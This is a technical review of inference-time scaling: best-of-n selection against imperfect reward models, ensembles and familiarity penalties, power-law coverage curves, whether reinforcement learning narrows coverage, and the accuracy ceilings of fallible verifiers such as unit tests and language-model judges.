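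Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, question whether to use a single score at all, because a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no numerical reward can represent this. Their method has a preference model compare every pair among N outputs, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 outputs. The method then computes the mix of outputs that no other output in the batch beats on average, and picks from that mix at random.

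The guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but it depends on a coverage number equal to one divided by the probability of the rarest possible output. With a million equally likely outputs, that number is a million, and the theorem requires several million samples. Individual long texts are far less likely than one in a million, so the guarantee is of little practical use for them, although Hosseini and colleagues report clear improvements over the reference policy in experiments.

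### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates an output by accident, others may not. Coste and colleagues tested this with sets of five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2.0. The first has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1, and also ranks higher on the mean minus half the variance, 2.0 to −1.5.

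With clean training labels, all three rules improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. Gold reward still declined under the mean with these noisy labels, but it didn't decline under the two cautious rules up to n = 12,500. Sets of four models worked about as well as sets of five, but sets of three worked noticeably worse.

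The percentages compare results at the largest n, where a single model trained on noisy labels was already past its peak. The gap would have been smaller at a well-chosen n. The experiment also could not reveal mistakes that the gold model shared with all five proxies.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such shared mistakes. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. Models that did about equally well on ordinary test data often gave their highest scores to different outputs. With 16 outputs to score, this happened more than half the time for two models from different pretraining runs.

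Selecting the best of up to 64 summaries of Reddit posts with a single reward model gave an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. These win rates may be overstated because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. The five models from different runs also had a significant advantage at n = 64 when a separate language model was the judge.

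True reward did not fall at these values of n. It did fall in reinforcement learning, where diverse sets made the decline rarer but did not eliminate it. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training comparisons to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. All five models gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging their scores could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues did not show this for best-of-n, but a scorer that favored the same features would presumably cause similar trouble at large n.

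*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula for how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging scorers. If the errors of m equally good scorers have a pairwise correlation of η, their average is as good as that of m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent scorers. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 2.

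Combining reward models can thus remove a decline caused by accidental differences between them, but not one caused by a fault they share. Scoring also takes several times as much computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, which attach several scoring heads to one shared network or average the parameters of several reward models. However, scorers that share a network probably share more mistakes.

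### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues take a different approach, which they call caution. They lower the score of outputs that look unusual, because a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on.

1. Take the reward model's internal activity at one layer as a description of each output.
2. Train a small second network to predict that activity, using only typical outputs of the reference policy.
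3. For each new output, measure the prediction error, which tends to be large when the output is unlike the training examples.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, and return the output with the highest result.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives peak accuracy and accuracy at n = 512.

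| Task | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with n, but their table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. The penalty made the decline much smaller but did not eliminate it. It also raised the peak, so the result is better than stopping at the right n alone would give.

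On the two harder tasks, using the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical answer, worked better than combining it with the reward model. These results are therefore stronger evidence that this reward model is weak than that combining the two is useful. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty favours answers that follow this format. In their example of a success, a short, correct and properly formatted answer moved from 976th place out of 1,000 to first.

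The versions of the second network with the lowest prediction error on training examples gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual outputs well and so failed to flag them. Replacing the reward model's activity with that of a random network worked much worse.

The method has an obvious drawback on open-ended tasks, which the study did not test. An unusually good poem may look as unfamiliar as a bad one, and the penalty would then lower both scores.

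### Choosing n from measured results

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n before true reward starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proposed HedgeTune, which uses outputs with known true rewards to set the strength of selection (for best-of-n, the value of n). They also proposed drawing the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution. According to Wang and colleagues, this comes close to exponential tilting when the scores are uniformly distributed.

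Wang and colleagues extend the idea from one setting to several. They collect a few prompts with known answers, generate candidates for each, and adjust the weights of several scorers to maximize the average true reward of the selected candidates. A weight can be negative, so a scorer that is usually wrong can still help.

Such a rule can only detect faults that occur in its calibration data. In the rambling example, 64 outputs for each of 100 prompts would include about six rambling answers, perhaps enough to show that the curve is flattening. With only five prompts, the data would most likely contain none, and the measured curve would rise all the way to n = 64.

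Choosing n also does not change how high true reward peaks. The best n for an average prompt may be too high for some prompts and too low for others, and Huang and colleagues point out that finding the turning point for each prompt may be impossible in practice.

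## How fast do pass rates rise when correct answers can be recognised?

If a scorer never makes mistakes, the pass rate equals coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Drawing more samples cannot lower the pass rate. For example, if one of 10,000 attempted proofs is valid, a proof checker will find it.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five tasks: two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs in the Lean language (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they drew 250 because each attempt is a long and costly editing session.

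| Task | Model | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, eight sizes | 0% (k = 1) | 0% (k = 10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |

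These models are long outdated, and their scores are now useful only for showing how performance changes with k. At the time, the best system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue, and a much weaker model scored higher with 250 attempts.

Repeated sampling helps only if the model has a realistic chance of producing a correct answer. The Pythia models each made 1.4 million attempts across the 140 CodeContests problems and never succeeded, so each model's average chance of success per attempt was very probably below about 2 in a million. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

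The MATH figures need some caution because the grading covers only the final answer. Many of these answers are short numbers, so a tiny model with 10,000 tries will get some of them right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in over 90%. They did not report such a check for Pythia-160M, whose 57% coverage probably includes many guesses. Lucky guesses are far less likely with a Lean proof or a program that must pass a test suite. Coverage on the word problems also assumes an oracle that has the correct answer, and the ordinary selection methods the team tried there fell far short of that coverage.

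Several samples from a cheap model can solve more problems than one sample from an expensive model, and cost less. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. For the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, GSM8K and the Lean proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

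### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly follow

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. At k = 1 the formula gives e^a, so a is the logarithm of the single-sample pass rate, and b determines how quickly further samples help.

The two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% and 56%, give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. The curve through them predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. It also predicts that 90% coverage would take nearly 900,000 attempts per issue, but nobody has tested this prediction.

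The formula fits worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departs from it. It also cannot describe a curve that levels off below 100%, because for any negative b, k^b shrinks towards zero as k grows and the predicted coverage approaches 100%.

When k is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the coverage curves of models from one family have nearly the same shape, but smaller models need more samples to reach the same coverage. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore takes roughly the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one.

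### Why average coverage rises so slowly

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At p = 5%, the chance that every attempt fails is 60% after 10 attempts and 0.6% after 100. Pass rates on whole benchmarks rise much more slowly because they average over problems of very different difficulty.

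Take three problems with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001.

| k | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 10% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each problem goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved over a fairly narrow range of k, but the three ranges are far apart, so the average rises by 29, 23 and 18 points over successive tenfold increases in samples. If each problem instead had an 18% chance of being solved by a single sample, the average would start at the same level but reach 87% by k = 10. The single-sample pass rate is therefore of little use for predicting how much repeated sampling will help, unless one also knows how difficulty varies across problems.

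With only three problems, the slow climb ends once the hardest one is solved. A lasting power law needs a supply of ever harder problems, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove. Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of success probabilities across problems is close to C·p^(s−1), where C and s are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure rate for large k is about

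∫ C·p^(s−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(s)·k^(−s),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When coverage is near 1, the failure rate is almost equal to −log(coverage), so this is the fitted formula with b = −s. In plainer terms, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share shrinks only as k^(−s). Under mild conditions the converse holds too, and a power law at large k implies a density of this form.

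Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on Brown's data for Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples increased, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average. They also predicted the power law's exponent by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, instead of fitting a line to the average curve. In tests on synthetic data, this made the relative error in the exponent about ten times smaller. However, after 1,000 samples, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 looks the same as an impossible one, so the forecast depends on the shape assumed for the distribution at success rates too low to measure.

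Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached much the same explanation using the beta distribution, and multiplied the result by a constant that lets coverage level off below 100%. Fits to Brown's curves typically gave s of about 0.35. At that value, doubling the number of attempts eventually removes only 22% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about seven times as many attempts. If the beta distribution's second parameter is 5, which is within the range Levi found, and there is no ceiling, coverage rises from 7% at k = 1 to 33% at 10, 66% at 100, 85% at 1,000 and 93% at 10,000.

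Levi also fitted the curves with a different model, in which successive attempts become more alike, so each adds less. The average curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two models. Differences in difficulty between problems are the better explanation, because Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate on individual problems falls exponentially with more attempts, as independence implies.

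### When thousands of samples are worth drawing

When rewards are roughly normally distributed, going from 4 samples to 1,000 only about triples the gain. If instead one output in a thousand is correct and all others are worthless, the same increase raises the gain from 0.09 standard deviations to 20. On such a problem, the gain is almost proportional to n until n approaches 1/p, where p is the probability that a single output is correct. Drawing many samples remains useful when a rare success is worth far more than a typical output and the scorer can recognise it.

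A developer with a reliable checker can also stop at the first success, so after k failures they must decide whether to make one more attempt. If p were known, the next attempt would be as likely to succeed as the first. Usually p is unknown, and each failure makes it more likely that the problem is very hard. In Levi's model with the values above, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 6.5% at the start, 0.33% after 100 failures and 0.035% after 1,000.

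On SWE-bench Lite, an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost 0.72 cents, so at first each solved issue cost about 4.5 cents in samples. Based on the fitted curve, solving one more issue after 250 failed attempts would cost roughly $12, or 260 times as much. That is still cheap compared with an hour of a programmer's time, provided that a test suite can reliably identify the fix.

### Parallel attempts in 2025 and 2026

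The cleanest recent evidence comes from Lean provers, because the checker rejects every invalid proof. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, which has 672 university competition problems. The model solved 48 problems with 32 independent attempts at each, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. Doubling the attempts therefore added 11 problems at the start of this range and 5 at the end. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a stronger closed system, had already solved 331, so even 2,048 attempts did not make up for the weaker model.

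On MiniF2F, which has easier, school-level problems, the same model's pass rate rose from 89.8% at k = 32 to 93.0% at k = 2,048. This 64-fold increase in attempts removed less than a third of the failures, compared with about three quarters at Levi's typical exponent. The model evidently solves most problems within a few attempts and has almost no chance on the rest.

Attempts can also build on each other. Goedel-Prover-V2, an earlier open model that revises its proofs after reading the checker's error messages, solved 57 PutnamBench problems at k = 32 and 86 at k = 184. It solved more problems than Pythagoras-Prover with the same number of attempts, but each of its attempts includes up to three rounds and a long history of text. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems with 1,024 fresh attempts, which Leang and colleagues estimate take slightly less attention computation than Goedel-Prover-V2's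 184. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show which strategy is better. The researchers suggest that revision saves effort when computation is limited but often carries an early mistake forward.

A frontier model with feedback can need only a handful of attempts to find a proof. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 longest problems in VeriContest, a benchmark of proofs about Rust programs. The model proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, at a median cost of $0.92 per proof. The attempts were sequential, so the result does not measure best-of-n, but it shows how much a reliable checker can add to a single attempt.

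Coverage on harder mathematics seemed to have a ceiling in 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 research-style problems with hard-to-guess answers.

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

The gain from each doubling shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that the model would never get past 50%, even with more runs. Pooling every run of every model in its records raised the total to 57%. A different tool extended coverage more than further samples from the same model did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems in 16 runs that no other model had solved, while GPT-5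 solved one such problem in 32 runs.

Later models passed that ceiling in a single run. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported scores of about 87% for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same tiers of FrontierMath. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch AI had since corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, which raised scores for all models. Part of the 2025 plateau may therefore have come from faulty problems, which no number of samples can solve. Brown and colleagues had found a similar fault in GSM8K, where the only one of 128 problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed in all 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer key.

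### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises the single-sample pass rate but may also reduce the variety that repeated sampling depends on.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k, the number of samples, was small, but the base models overtook them at large k. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a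 model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not teach it new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the written solutions of a stronger one, raised coverage at every k.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose training raises the success probability on one problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises by almost 20 points. At k = 256, the first problem is almost certain to be solved with or without the training, but coverage on the second falls from 92% to 23%.

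Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why the rare successes disappear. Training usually draws about eight attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. When they do, the model learns almost nothing from that problem under GRPO, a common method that compares attempts within a group. Updates on other problems also make the model's outputs less varied, so the rare correct solution can vanish before training reinforces it. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the base model failed all eight attempts. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved both pass@1 and coverage over ordinary GRPO.

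In the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept the net decline but argue that it hides a gain. They followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which concentrates training on such problems.

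| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 20.7% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

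Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to reduce coverage, and much of the loss came from training for too long. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The evidence that training can raise coverage above the base model's is weaker. On three of the four benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, and its 10-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Lucky guesses favour whichever model gives more varied answers. They cannot explain the whole dispute, though, because Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

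Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from bases that already reasoned at length. Problems that the base failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points to any gain in pass@1, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. Eight attempts are too few to show what happens at k = 256, but the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that new abilities are rare. Yang also found that, under tight limits on answer length, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished within the limit. Comparisons of coverage can therefore depend on the length limit as well as on k.

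Other researchers look for ways to make training work on problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model needs some external structure, such as a curriculum, before it can learn from rewards on these problems. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar middle position, in which training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

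Which model is better depends on k. In the table, the GRPO model falls behind its base between k = 4 and k = 16 on both benchmarks. These are small open models, and none of the studies tested the largest commercial ones. A developer who has a reliable checker and can run hundreds of attempts should compare candidate models at that number of attempts, because the model with the highest pass@1 may solve fewer problems over that many attempts.

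## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

Few verifiers are as reliable as a proof checker. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, accuracy can level off or fall while coverage keeps rising.

An early example is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K problems. The team built a verifier in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied.
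2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second model to predict that label.

With 6-billion-parameter models, best-of-n accuracy on new problems rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger batches eventually contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The labels may have contributed, since they marked a solution correct if it reached the right number, even through faulty reasoning. The verifier may also have relied on coarse cues instead of checking each step. A large solver with a small verifier worked well, and did much better than a small solver with a large verifier.

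Selection still helped a great deal at moderate n. With 100 samples, the 6-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

### A vote among the top-ranked samples

Cobbe and colleagues improved accuracy further by letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. Suppose the top five solutions, in order of score, end in 18, 24, 24, 31 and 24. Ordinary best-of-n returns 18, but the vote returns 24. With voting, a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly gets only one vote.

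Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples. The best number of voters grew about 6 to 10 times while the number of samples grew 32 times. Voting among the top solutions resembles Sriraman and Block's proposal to pick at random from the top N/M outputs, because neither method lets one extreme score decide the result. Voting also uses the agreement between solutions, but it fails if the wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly share the same answer.

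### Majority voting and its limit

Voting also works without a verifier. The program groups the samples by final answer and returns the most common one, a method also called self-consistency. It suits tasks with short answers that a program can compare, but not essays or proofs.

As n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability of the model giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer and more samples rarely change the result. Suppose only two answers are possible. If the model gives the correct one 60% of the time, the vote is right 65% of the time with 3 samples and 85% with 25. If the model gives it 30% of the time, the vote is right 22% of the time with 3 samples and 2% with 25. Accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most likely answer is correct.

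The correct answer can win a vote without an absolute majority. If it has a probability of 20% and no wrong answer has more than 5%, a large enough vote will select it. Still, the number of correct samples predicts the result well. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes votes among 32 samples on 472 GSM8K problems that had both right and wrong samples. The vote was right 99.7% of the time when most samples were correct, but 19.3% of the time when correct samples were a minority, which is slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

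Brown and colleagues measured how far three selection methods fall short of coverage on MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods were a majority vote, picking the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. From 100 to 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement among the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

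All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. The plain vote did so because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples adds to coverage but doesn't change which answer is most common. The reward model ranked high on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and could in principle have selected such an answer, but only by scoring it above the 999 wrong ones.

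Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the gap. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning behind most of the same model's correct GSM8K answers, even on problems it rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had valid solutions to pick out.

### The ceiling for a yes/no verifier

Some verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose that a program draws samples until the verifier accepts one, and returns that one. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the share of correct samples that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. A single sample is both correct and accepted with probability

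a = τp,

and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = τp + f(1 − p).

The program returns a correct answer on draw i if the verifier rejects the first i − 1 samples and the next one is both correct and accepted. This has probability (1 − s)^(i−1)·a. Adding up the first n draws gives

accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted samples that are correct, and it doesn't depend on n. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, which approaches 1 as n grows. So a/s is a ceiling on accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds if the program draws all n samples and picks at random among those the verifier accepts.

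If 5% of samples are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones, then 4.5% of all samples are both correct and accepted (a = 0.045), and 14% are accepted in total (s = 0.14). The ceiling on accuracy is 0.045/0.14, or about 32%.

| n | Coverage | Accuracy with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 31% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
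| 100 | 99% | 32% |

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted sample is correct are the original odds multiplied by τ/f. Here the original odds are 1 to 19 and τ/f is 9, so the final odds are 9 to 19. To raise the ceiling to 90%, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong samples instead of 10%.

The same verifier is nearly useless on harder problems. If only one sample in a thousand is correct, its ceiling is 0.9%. This limitation is serious because harder problems are where a developer would want thousands of samples. A proof checker avoids this limitation because its f is zero. If it sometimes rejects a valid proof, the program only has to draw more samples.

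When n is small, rejecting correct samples can noticeably lower accuracy. Iyengar analyzed a 32-billion-parameter coding agent's attempts at 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, in which a language model judge scored each fix. With one attempt per issue, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to fall back on. The paper's method chooses a threshold from a small labelled sample. It did not use the judge for one attempt, and it chose a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

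With a yes/no verifier, the formula's predicted accuracy on any one problem never falls as n grows. Picking the highest-scoring answer instead can make accuracy fall, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues. Iyengar shows that with this rule, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

### Unit tests that miss bugs

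Program tests are a common yes/no verifier, and they often miss bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark of short programming problems. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the programs were actually correct. For most models, they drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

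One problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution converted fractional numbers to whole ones. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single unfiltered attempt. These models can't match that accuracy however many samples they draw, because extra samples raise the chance of finding a program that passes but don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

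Iyengar's data seem to show the opposite. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The results are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o writes a correct program 90% of the time and Vicuna 10% of the time, and that all correct programs pass. With Iyengar's rates, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

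Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They scored a correct program that passes as 1, a wrong program that passes as -c, and no passing program as 0. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if the fraction of passing programs on that problem that are correct is more than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4.

Easy problems are usually solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. With c = 4, the best number of attempts per problem was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models the researchers plotted, even if computation was free. When c was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The best number was much higher for some models, including Code Llama, when c was low, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed so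 much.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the dataset's own correct solutions and found that some of them failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some of these failures occurred because the problem allows several correct outputs but the tests accept only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same code. Repeated sampling gives an incorrect program more chances to pass such a test by luck. The effect was small here, since removing those issues left the coverage curve about the same.

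### Does checking again help?

A developer can run the verifier several times on each sample and take the majority verdict. If the verifier's mistakes were independent, a majority of three checks in the example with a 32% ceiling would accept 97.2% of correct samples and 2.8% of wrong ones, which would raise the ceiling to 65%.

In practice, a verifier tends to accept a convincing wrong answer every time, and other verifiers tend to accept it too. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1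 points.

The same judges' mistakes were more independent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Using nine verdicts instead of one improved accuracy by 1.2 points at n = 4, 3.3 at n = 16 and 4.8 at n = 64. Extra checks raise the ceiling only if they increase τ/f, which a developer can find out only by testing the verifier on problems with known answers.

### Verifiers that reason before judging

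A reward model gives its score immediately. More recent verifiers first write out an analysis of the solution, which takes more computation but can find errors that a quick judgment misses.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check them itself. For each check, the model rewrote a solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Each solution's score was the average of up to 50 verdicts. If the best solutions had nearly the same score but different answers, the model compared each pair 100 times.

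On one AIME 2024 problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, so a majority vote returned 1. Only one solution gave the correct answer, 601, and it passed 98% of its checks. The next-highest pass rate was 76%, for a wrong answer, and solutions with the answer 1 passed at most 36%. Voting could not have found the correct answer to this problem at any n. Across the whole competition, a vote among 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

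With the number of checks per solution fixed, the verifier became better at finding a correct solution as n grew, even though it had more wrong ones to reject. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger batch is more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, which makes it easier to confirm. Comparing solutions directly also helped. The method solved 467 of 500 MATH problems with these comparisons and 457 without them, while a majority vote solved 460.

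The checking was expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question, or about $200 if a preliminary round of checks discarded weak solutions first.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a separate verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. They left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because these could teach the verifier to judge how hard a problem is instead of whether the solution is correct. During training, its accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its analyses became longer.

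Their selection rule combines the verifier with voting. It gives each distinct final answer the score

r − α·ln(NM) / (N_i·M + 1),

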